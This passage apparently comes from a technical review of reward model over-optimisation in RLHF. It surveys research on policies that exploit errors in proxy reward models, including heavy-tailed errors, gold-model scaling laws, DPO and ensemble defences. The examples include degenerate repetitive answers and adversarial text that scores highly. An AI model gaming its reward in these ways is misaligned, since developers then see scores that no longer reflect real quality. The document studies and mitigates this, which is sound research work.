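Here λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, unrelated to the λ in the variance rule. Suppose ordinary responses score 0.5, one worthless response in 10,000 scores 1.0, and β is 0.05. The policy would give the worthless response 69% of the time under the KL penalty, but 0.11% of the time under the chi-squared penalty, because the chi-squared factor grows only linearly with the score. A larger β would also protect the KL policy here, but earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that in some cases no β gives the KL policy the best possible guarantee.

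The algorithm draws samples to estimate λ, then accepts each response with probability proportional to this factor and returns the first one accepted. For a fixed β, the guarantee holds for any large enough number of samples. Choosing the best β would require knowing C and ε, so in practice developers have to tune it.

The researchers tested the method on mathematics and chemistry questions with four reward models, drawing up to 8,192 responses from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n made accuracy on grade-school mathematics 5.6% worse than that of a single sample, while the pessimistic method made it 0.9% better, about one standard error. The pessimistic method did better in eight of the 12 combinations of reward model and test, though many of the differences could be chance. It also used the best β for each case, while best-of-n always used all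 8,192 samples, even if fewer would have been better.

### When errors are occasionally enormous

A KL penalty relies on the assumption that a policy can't gain much reward without moving far from its starting point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this assumption fails if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed* and make its scores heavy-tailed too. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of a value above x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

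Suppose the probability of an error above x is 1/x² when x is large. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses. A policy that produces them once in 100 responses, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 10 points of average reward with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses, it also gains at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats. A policy can therefore reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. True quality hardly changes, because nearly all the responses are the same as before. If the errors were normal with standard deviation 1, gaining 10 points from errors alone would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

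Choosing only responses above a very high score leads to the same problem. If the errors are independent of quality and sufficiently heavier-tailed than it, the average quality of the chosen responses falls back to that of ordinary ones as the threshold rises, because a huge score almost always comes from a huge error. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the researchers prove that weakening the KL penalty enough can raise true quality to any level.

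The choice of combining rule matters more with heavy tails. With the 1/x² tail, a single model overrates a response by more than 10 points 1% of the time. If five models have independent errors, their mean does so roughly 0.2% of the time, since one huge error is enough to raise it. The median does so 0.001% of the time, because at least three models must be that wrong at once, and the minimum does so once in 10 billion times. If all five models share the same error, every rule overrates the response by that much 1% of the time.

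Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models give heavy-tailed scores. On 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, the scores of the larger reward model, Starling, were roughly normal. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, it was unclear whether Starling's scores were heavy-tailed. When they searched directly for text that Starling would score highly, the best they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02.

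These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but the researchers could measure only the scores, not the errors. The guarantee for light-tailed errors also requires the errors to be independent of quality, which the researchers say is probably untrue in practice. For example, if a reward model overrates long answers, and length beyond some point makes answers worse, optimisation can lower true quality even when the errors are light-tailed.

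## Over-optimisation measured with simulated annotators

Developers can't predict from theory how soon optimisation will start to do harm. To measure this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised policies in small steps and used a gold reward model, instead of human annotators, to judge their quality after each step.

### The gold-model design

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the simulated annotator is the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human labels. This model, called the gold reward model, scored pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the higher-scoring response always counted as the preferred one. The researchers made 100,000 comparisons this way, held out 10% for validation, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n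 or PPO, and tracked the gold model's score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

The gold model is larger than the proxies so that a proxy learning from it is in a similar position to a reward model learning from people. Coste and colleagues, who later tested ensembles with the same design, explain that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully.

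Comparisons don't fix a score's zero point, so the researchers shifted every model's scores to average zero for the starting policy. They also scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an explanation of potholes, with scores of 0.95 and 0.55. The gold score varies erratically on single prompts, and a clear trend appears only in the average over many.

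### The two curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The average gold score then follows

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b are positive and differ between the two methods. In both formulas, a determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and b determines how soon it starts to fall.

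For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it is a²/(4b). If a is 1 and b is 0.1, the score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, or 25 nats, and falls back to zero at d = 10, or 100 nats. Nobody would reach this peak in practice, because 25 nats of best-of-n takes about 200 billion samples. If b is 0.2, the score peaks at only 1.25, at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b·d. If a is 1 and b is 0.4, the peak is 1.8, at a KL divergence of 20 nats. If b is 0.5, the peak is 1.4, at 7.4 nats. The score also declines more slowly after the peak than it does with best-of-n. At twice the peak's d, the reinforcement learning curve still has 61% of its peak gain for any a and b, while the best-of-n curve has lost all of its gain.

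Gao, Schulman and Hilton found both formulas by trial and error. The one for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

The proxy score, the only one a developer can see in practice, was harder to predict. It rises roughly in proportion to d, but neither a straight line nor the two formulas predicted it well at larger distances.

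The researchers think the coefficient a reflects the winner's curse, and that b, which makes the gold score fall, comes mostly from responses unlike the training data. They did not test this interpretation separately.

### The effects of model size and data

With the policy and the data held fixed, larger proxies produced higher gold scores. Under best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. Under reinforcement learning, b fell as the proxies grew, while a stayed nearly the same. In the example above, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak from 1.4 to 1.8 and moves it from 7.4 to 20 nats. Because the trends are smooth, researchers can estimate the peak for a size they haven't tried.

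More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance, which corresponds to a loss of 0.693. Repeating the data barely helped. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

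The researchers also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. If so, developers could use this loss to compare proxies from the same family. The benchmark results for PPO show that this comparison is less reliable when the reward models are built on different starting models.

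Contrary to expectation, a larger policy did not exploit the proxy sooner. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a better position than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also about the same. This comparison covers only two policy sizes.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a more mixed result for policies that write stories. Its reward models read two stories and state in words which is better. With reward models that reasoned before answering, gold ratings peaked around training step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter policy, around step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter policy, and near the end of the 460 recorded steps for two smaller policies. With reward models that answered directly, larger policies reached higher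 gold ratings. The two studies may not conflict, since a large policy might move the same distance in fewer steps.

### New comparisons during training

Developers often collect new comparisons from the current policy and retrain the reward model, as Meta did for Llama 2. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used their formula to estimate how much this helps. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each, the final gold score is higher by

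b · d · log k

With a = 1, b = 0.4 and d = 4.5, retraining once at the halfway point would raise the gold score from 1.8 to 3.0. This calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It fails for many short rounds, because each round would lie near the start, where the formula doesn't hold.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a gold model. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round as the proxies came closer to the gold model, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, although it limited how far the policy could be optimised.

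### What a KL penalty changes

Gao, Schulman and Hilton used no KL penalty in most of their experiments, because the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score. It only made the policy settle at a certain KL divergence, which affected the gold score in the same way as stopping training early.

The researchers warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. Even with no explicit penalty, PPO limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version. In their experiments, this limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty did, and they don't know why.

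### A limit set by the number of comparisons

These experiments showed that more data helps but gave no formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, which contains the bound introduced in the previous section:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

As before, σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and p is the probability that a given response is a possible answer to the prompt. The bound is the smaller of two limits, one set by the KL budget K and the other by the number of comparisons M.

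K limits the gain in reward because good responses are rare. If rewards are normally distributed, the share of responses at least t standard deviations above average is roughly e^(−t²/2). A policy that gives only those responses multiplies their probability by about e^(t²/2), so its KL divergence from the original policy is about t²/2 nats. A divergence of K nats therefore allows a gain of at most √(2K) standard deviations, or 4 when K is 8. Best-of-n comes close to this limit when the reward model is perfect. Choosing the best of 8,192 responses gives a divergence of 8 nats and a gain of about 3.8 standard deviations.

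M limits the achievable reward because M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are possible answers to a given prompt. Choosing any other response gains nothing on average, because the analysis treats rewards as independent. The policy therefore can't do better than the best of the 2pM, which is at most about √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations above average. This limit would hold even if the data revealed the exact reward of every response they include, so it doesn't depend on label noise.

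The paper also shows that a policy can get close to the bound. The method is to take √(2M) responses, about 770 for 300,000 comparisons, and compare every pair once. If the labels are noisy, each response is ranked by its share of wins. The gain is then about σ · √(2 · min(K, log(p√(2M)))) when K and p√(2M) are large. For large M this logarithm is about half the one in the upper bound, so the two gains differ by a factor of at most about √2.

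To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena and sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter policy. Pairing the responses gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, then used each proxy to choose among n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For every proxy they recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

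This peak was close to a linear function of √(log M). With the smallest proxy and labels that always matched the gold score, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M. For the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter proxies, the line in √(log M) explained 98.9% and 97.2%. The fits were almost as good when the researchers reweighted the 8,192 responses by the exponential of their proxy scores, which imitates the ideal policy under a KL penalty. With noisy labels, a third of which contradicted the gold scores, the figures fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%.

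The results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are weaker evidence for growth with √(log M). A linear function of log M fitted the smallest proxy's results about as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The two are hard to tell apart because √(log M) plotted against log M is almost straight between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, bending by only about 4% of its total rise. With accurate labels, √(log M) predicted the results for the two larger proxies significantly better than log M did.

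The experiment also differs from the theory in that the test prompts were new, so hardly any of the responses to them could have appeared in the comparisons. The proxies' gains therefore came from generalisation, so the good fit supports the shape of the formula more than the argument for it.

### Choosing a KL budget

The bound suggests that the KL budget should grow with log(pM). A smaller budget misses some of the possible improvement, and a larger one adds risk without raising the limit on the gain. Ten times as many comparisons would justify at most 2.3 more nats, which under best-of-n means ten times as many samples. The construction that comes close to the bound makes full use of only 1.15 of those nats, so the right increase may lie between 1.15 and 2.3 nats.

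Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the rule can't give the budget itself. A developer would first have to find the peak for one amount of data by having people judge the policy at several distances, and could then use the rule to adjust the budget as the dataset grew. Even this adjustment has only theoretical support, because Aouad and colleagues fitted the peak's height, not the KL divergence at which it occurred.

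A developer who is unsure where the peak lies loses little by stopping early. On Gao, Schulman and Hilton's best-of-n curve, stopping at 64% of the peak's KL divergence gives 96% of the maximum gain, and stopping at 25% gives 75%. In the example with a peak at 25 nats, these stopping points are 16 and 6.25 nats. But a very tight limit can forgo much of the possible gain. When Raychev and colleagues lowered the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002, the policy's highest gold rating rose from under 400 to over 1,100 Elo points. On this scale, a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of comparisons.

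Each method also needs its own KL budget, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. The two methods look more alike when researchers plot the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning eventually reaches a higher peak gold score. No budget is safe if the reward model's scores are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues say this result covers training with a fixed cap on the KL divergence, or with a penalty that adjusts itself to reach a target. They recommend a bounded or light-tailed reward function.

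### Policies trained without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Instead, it uses the Bradley-Terry loss to fit the policy's own implied reward, β · log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], to the comparisons. This reward is high for responses that training has made more probable. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether over-optimisation also occurs with DPO.

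They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had used. They tried DPO and two methods with other loss functions, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of β for each. GPT-4 judged the resulting summaries against the ones in the dataset.

Under all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak KL constraints, the policies performed best after a quarter of one pass over the data. IPO, whose loss aims for a fixed gap instead of an ever larger one, was the least affected, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its starting point and deteriorated almost at once. Policy size may matter more here than in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments because the policy is also its own reward model.

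The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the form used for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The data therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but they aren't enough to choose between the two formulas.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how loosely the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the data contain two contradictory labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The loss is lowest whenever training has changed the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. The policy could therefore produce A and B half the time each, or almost always produce C, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so many different policies can minimise the loss. When the researchers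 trained a small network on a single comparison between two paths through a tree of choices, all three methods moved substantial probability to paths absent from the data.

### What a simulated annotator can't show

A gold model is also a network, so it can make the same mistakes as the proxies. In the riddle above, it scored the answer about potholes slightly higher than "A sponge". If a proxy shares an error with the gold model, optimisation raises both scores, and the result looks like an improvement.

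Suppose a proxy's score is the sum of true quality, an error it shares with the gold model, and an error of its own, all independent and normally distributed with the same variance. Each part then accounts for a third of any gain from selection. When the proxy score rises by 3 points, the gold score rises by 2 and quality by only 1. The gap between the proxy and gold scores would show only the proxy's own error, not the shared one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton built the gold model, proxies and policies from GPT-3 models, and they list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real annotators. They also treat the labels as the truth, which leaves out cases where people prefer an answer that only appears to meet their request.

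Raychev and colleagues may have found a preference shared by the gold model and some of its proxies. Their gold model had 32 billion parameters and learned from the votes that stories received on Reddit. Proxies that reasoned before answering agreed with it more often on a fixed test set than proxies that answered directly, but the direct proxies trained the policy with the higher gold rating in seven of eight comparisons. The gold model also answers directly and comes from the same model family, so it may share preferences with those proxies. When another model from that family judged 80 pairs of stories, it chose the policy trained with direct proxies in 42, which is no clear advantage. In one setting, 94% of the stories that policy wrote when its gold rating peaked began with the same line.

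Labels from a gold model can also be too consistent to reproduce over-optimisation. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained policies on human labels and on labels from prompted language models, and judged each policy with the same kind of annotator that had supplied its labels. With human labels, the win rate rose and then fell as optimisation continued. With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, it kept rising, even though the prompted model agreed with the majority of three people about as often as another person did. The decline reappeared when the researchers used 13 simulated annotators and reversed a quarter of the labels at random.

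Gao, Schulman and Hilton found over-optimisation even though their labels had no noise. Presumably their proxies still made enough mistakes to cause it because they were much smaller than the gold model. Anyone who simulates annotators therefore has to choose the proxy's size and the amount of label noise, and both choices affect how severe over-optimisation looks.

Dubois and colleagues also found that the training methods ranked almost identically in simulated and human experiments, but the size of the improvement did not carry over from simulation to people. According to the simulated judges, PPO raised the policy's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 36.7% to 46.8%. When people judged the best PPO policy trained on the noisy simulated labels, it won 43% of the time, compared with 44% for the model it started from.

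## Ensembles tested with simulated annotators

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment with five proxies instead of one to see whether combining their scores would stop the gold score from falling.

### Five reward models that differ only in their seeds

The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, trained on human preferences. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy generated two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model's scores determined which one was labelled as preferred. In one version of the data, the labels always matched the gold scores. In the other, the researchers reversed a random 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

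The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained network and made five passes over the same pairs. Only the random seed differed, which changed the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data. Every proxy trained on the full dataset instead of a random resample, because reward models trained on less data do worse.

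For best-of-n, they drew up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Generating and scoring the responses took about 700 GPU hours. They combined the scores from the 44-million-parameter proxies by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus half the variance. With clean labels, each rule raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average result for a single proxy. With noisy labels, the gain was up to about 75%.

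Using the mean still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, while the two conservative rules showed no decline. The noisy case is the more informative test because over-optimisation was hard to produce with clean labels within 12,500 samples, so there was little for an ensemble to prevent.

The percentages depend on where the gold score's zero lies, so win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensemble chose a response with a higher gold score than a single proxy's choice about 58% of the time, whichever rule the researchers used. The table gives this win rate, in per cent, for the smallest and largest proxies with noisy labels.

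| Proxy size | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, mean minus variance | PPO, mean | PPO, mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 | 56.2 | 63.1 |

The variance penalty added only a few points under best-of-n but seven or eight under PPO. Under PPO, averaging the smallest proxies was hardly better than using one. The ensembles also helped when the proxies were almost as large as the policy.

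In 3,000 steps of PPO with no KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it with no visible loss of performance. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2 to stop it, which lowered the final gold score considerably. With noisy labels, the mean gave its best result at 0.1. Extending training to 10,000 steps with noisy labels and a coefficient of 0.01 left the ensembles' gold scores close to their best values, so a developer in this setting would not have to know when to stop training.

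The proxies' disagreement during training helps explain the difference between the rules. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean score, but only by about 20% when the objective included a variance penalty with a weight of 0.1. Training on the mean evidently moves the policy towards responses that some proxies score too highly.

The results did not depend much on the settings. Four proxies did noticeably better than three, but a fifth added little. Most reasonable weights on the variance worked, and the ensembles still helped when 35% of the labels were wrong.

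The researchers also published sample answers. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained with PPO against a single proxy named the right one, then repeated that it was "a major hub" until the answer ended. The policies trained with the conservative ensemble rules didn't repeat themselves, but one placed the airport 43 miles away and the other 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south of the centre.

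One result suggests why an ensemble is useful even when its members are so similar. Among the five 44-million-parameter proxies trained on clean labels, best-of-n did not over-optimise against the one with the highest validation loss, but did against others with lower losses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation losses are equally robust to optimisation. If developers can't use validation loss to identify unreliable proxies, an ensemble at least protects them from choosing one by accident.

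Training for five passes may have made the ensembles look more useful than they would be in a typical reward model project. Ouyang and colleagues stopped after one pass to avoid overfitting, as did Meta. Proxies that partly memorise noisy labels probably make more errors that depend on the seed, which are the errors an ensemble can cancel. The paper doesn't compare ensembles trained for different numbers of passes.

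### Ensembles that share most of their weights

Five separate reward models take five times the memory and computation of one, and PPO also needs memory for the policy. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) could not run PPO with even three separate 7-billion-parameter reward models. Several teams have therefore tried to keep the benefits of an ensemble while sharing most of the weights among its members. The table shows roughly how many parameters each design would need for scoring if the underlying network had 7 billion.

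| Design | What the members share | What differs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three full models | only their starting weights | the whole network | 21 billion |
| Three output heads | the network | a linear output layer | 7 billion plus about 12,000 |
| Three adapters | the network's main weights | an output layer and small corrections to the network | up to about 7.2 billion |
| Merged experts | everything, after merging | some layers, during training only | 7 billion |

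**Output heads.** Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, gave one network three output layers, or heads, and used the lowest of their three scores. The proxy and the policy had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model 6.7 billion. Over 15 passes of PPO, a policy trained against an ordinary reward model over-optimised. Policies trained against the three heads or against three full models reached higher gold scores, which were similar to each other. The network with three heads was trained for one pass over the preference data and each full model for three, so the full ensemble took about nine times as much training.

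The heads worked surprisingly well given how little they can disagree. If two heads have weights w₁ and w₂, their scores for a response differ by (w₁ − w₂) · h, plus a constant, where h is the hidden state they share. If h contains no information about whether a claim is false, no head can penalise the claim for being false. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work by Gleave and Irving, who found that disagreement between such heads was only weakly related to the reward model's errors on summaries. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that their own dataset, which has more open-ended questions, may explain the better result. Gleave and Irving also tried using an ensemble's uncertainty to choose which pairs to label next, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that this did no better than choosing at random.

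**Adapters.** Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, gives members more room to differ. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two narrow matrices, so that an input z produces

W·z + B·A·z

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, A and B together contain about 66,000, or 0.4% as many. Each ensemble member has its own A and B.

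Zhang and colleagues found that adapters alone did poorly on a network that had never learned to predict rewards, so they first trained the whole network with three output heads on simulated preferences, then trained the adapters on human preferences. GPT-4, rather than a gold model, judged the resulting answers. Ensembles won more often than a single reward model under both best-of-n and PPO, and adapters gave the best PPO results. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the policy trained with adapters scored 4.35 and the one trained with heads scored 4.20, each with a margin of about 0.1, so the difference could be due to chance.

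Subtracting a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation from its mean reward worked no better than using the mean alone. This may not contradict Coste and colleagues' results, because Zhang and colleagues stopped best-of-n at 200 samples, or 4.3 nats, which is about half as many nats as Coste and colleagues reached.

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that adapters trained from different seeds were too alike to give useful estimates of uncertainty. They therefore added a term to the loss that rewards differences between the members' A matrices. To compute it, they stack the matrices into one and divide the sum of its singular values by the square root of the sum of their squares. For two members with a single row each, the ratio is 1 if both rows are (1, 0) and 1.41 if one is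 (1, 0) and the other is (0, 1).

During reinforcement learning, they took the ensemble's average score and subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation of its members' scores, measured relative to that standard deviation's average over earlier responses. They argue that a KL penalty alone is weak against some bad responses. For example, if the policy has become half as likely as the starting model to give a response, the logarithm in the KL penalty is −0.69, so the penalty adds to the reward when the policy samples that response. An uncertainty penalty can still lower the reward in this case.

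They tested this on Reddit summaries with labels from a 6-billion-parameter gold model, and on conversations with human labels, where another reward model judged the policy. Averaging the adapters' scores did not prevent over-optimisation, but the uncertainty penalty did. The method's weakness is that its Bradley-Terry loss applies only to the members' average score. Two members can disagree by amounts that cancel in the average, which raises the standard deviation and so the measured uncertainty, even if the average is right.

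**Merged experts.** *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trains several copies of part of the network, then merges them into one. It copies the network's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, to make eight "experts". One shared expert processes every token and contributes 75% of each layer's output. A router chooses two, four or six of the other seven, depending on the version, to supply the remaining 25%. After training, the method takes a weighted average of the experts' parameters, again giving the shared expert 75% of the weight.

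The merged model took about twice as long to train as an ordinary one but scored responses equally fast. An ensemble of four took four times as long to train and to score. With a 1.1-billion-parameter network, policies trained against the merged models that had used four or six routed experts generally got higher gold scores than policies trained against the ensembles, but the gold score still declined after its peak. When GPT-4.1 nano compared answers, the six-expert version beat the mean of four models on 22.0% of prompts and lost on 17.6%, with the rest tied. The four-expert version won on 11.8% and lost on 17.1%.

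These results are harder to interpret than Coste and colleagues' because Fu and Xue trained the gold model on the same human preferences as the proxies, instead of using it to label the proxies' training data. The gold model may therefore have learned some of the same mistakes. Their ordinary reward model was also weak. On a separate helpfulness test, it chose the preferred response 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The ensembles scored about 55% and the six-expert model 57.6%.

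### A KL penalty that grows with uncertainty

Instead of lowering the score of an uncertain response, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, made it more costly for the policy to favour one. They multiplied the KL penalty by the variance of the reward estimate, σ²:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · σ²(x, y) · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Suppose the starting policy gives responses A and B equally often. A scores 2 with a variance of 4, B scores 1 with a variance of 0.5, and β is 1. The ideal policy gives A 73% of the time under an ordinary KL penalty, but only 28% of the time under the weighted penalty, because B's score, though lower, is much less uncertain. Banerjee and colleagues state a simpler formula for the ideal policy, which multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/(βσ²)) and rescales the results, but this is exact only if all responses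 have the same variance.

They also proved that a closely related method is no more likely than its ordinary counterpart to leave the policy worse than it started. In a simulation with three possible responses, the probability of ending up worse fell from 39% to 0.15%. The proof assumes that the reward model's errors are normally distributed with zero mean and known variance, and are independent across responses. The independence assumption fails if the reward model overrates every long answer.

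For their main test, the researchers put ten output heads on a 2-billion-parameter network. The heads' scores for the same response typically had a variance above 3. The heads also differed in the gaps between their scores for preferred and rejected responses, so the variance didn't come only from different zero points. The researchers then trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small language model, with each penalty and judged them with a larger reward model.

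With the ordinary penalty, 29% of the policies ended up worse than the starting policy, compared with 5% with the weighted penalty. The average reward was about the same, at 0.31 and 0.34, but the weighted penalty made the results far more consistent. A developer normally trains one policy, not 80, so consistency is a benefit even without a higher average.

However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of uncertainty from that of a stronger penalty. The ordinary runs gave the KL penalty a weight of 1, while the weighted runs used the variance as the weight, which was probably above 3 for most responses. Making the penalty three or four times stronger for every response would also keep policies closer to their starting point and might make the results more consistent. The researchers did not test this.

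In six further comparisons, prompted language models gave each response a range of plausible scores. Training used a random score from the range, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. This design guarantees that the errors are independent, as the theory requires. In all six comparisons, the weighted penalty reduced the share of policies that got worse, though in one case only from 48% to 41%.

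### A report that early caution can backfire

Developers can also train conservatively before they optimise against a reward model, by keeping the policy close to its starting point while it learns from a fixed set of preferences. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made later over-optimisation worse.

They first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at β values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. A higher β keeps the policy closer to the original model. They then trained each version with reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics problems, using the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward. The true reward was the share of problems the policy answered correctly.

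To measure over-optimisation, they divided the proxy reward and the true reward by their starting values, then subtracted the true reward from the proxy. They added up the positive differences over the run. The total rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

Their explanation is that a high β narrows the range of responses the policy gives. The reward models disagree more about these responses, and reinforcement learning then finds ones that some of the models overrate. Disagreement did rise with β, with standard deviations of 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09.

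The other measurements fit the explanation poorly. Entropy, which measures how varied the policy's choice of tokens is, was nearly the same for all three versions, at 0.81 to 0.82. The researchers had first proposed that the high-β policy's responses were further from the reward models' training data, but they were closer. The researchers also set out to show mathematically that entropy falls as β rises, but the proof in their appendix ends with the opposite result.

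The damage measure has a more serious problem. The difference was negative for most of the training, and for the lowest β it reached about −3 million. A value that extreme is possible only if one of the starting values used as divisors was close to zero. If the starting accuracy was close to zero, almost any later correct answer would look like an enormous improvement in true reward and count as no damage. The low total for the lowest β might then come from the division rather than the policy's behaviour.

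The design also changed two things at once, because the same β scaled the KL penalty in the second stage. The most conservative version therefore had a much stronger penalty during reinforcement learning too. With only three values of β, totals unrelated to β would still come out in increasing order one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they need more values, models and tasks. For now, their result is a reason to test whether early caution helps, but not good evidence that it does harm. It also provides little evidence about conservative scoring rules, since the team optimised the average of the three reward models.

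### Errors that are easy to average out

With a gold model, researchers can see when quality starts to fall and compare every rule on the same responses. Coste and colleagues' experiments therefore give good evidence that conservative rules can nearly eliminate over-optimisation when the reward models' errors differ enough. The experiments don't measure how often errors differ that much outside a simulation, and the way these studies produced errors probably favours ensembles.

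If a quarter of the labels are reversed at random, the better response is still labelled as preferred three-quarters of the time, so with enough data every proxy would learn the right order. With limited data, each proxy fits different noise in the labels, and combining their scores cancels some of the resulting errors.

If annotators instead shared a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, every proxy would learn the same mistake, and no combining rule could remove it. Coste and colleagues did not simulate such a bias. They suggest testing ensembles on other datasets and with larger models, and checking whether the gains remain when developers keep retraining the reward model on new comparisons.

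*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which the true reward was known but the errors were not simulated. A policy solved grade-school mathematics problems, and four language models from different developers judged whether each solution was correct. The reward was the average log probability they gave to "Yes". Training was smoother than with one judge. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

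These four models differed from one another far more than five copies of one network with different seeds, but they shared enough errors for the policy to exploit. However, they were prompted judges rather than reward models trained on preferences. The experiment also tested only averaging, which had failed in Coste and colleagues' noisy simulations too, so it does not show whether taking the minimum or penalising variance would have done better.

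## Ensembles tested on human preference data

An ensemble can cancel only the errors that its members don't share. In simulations with randomly reversed labels, many errors aren't shared, but two studies from 2022 had already suggested that real reward models share more of their errors.

### Two early signs

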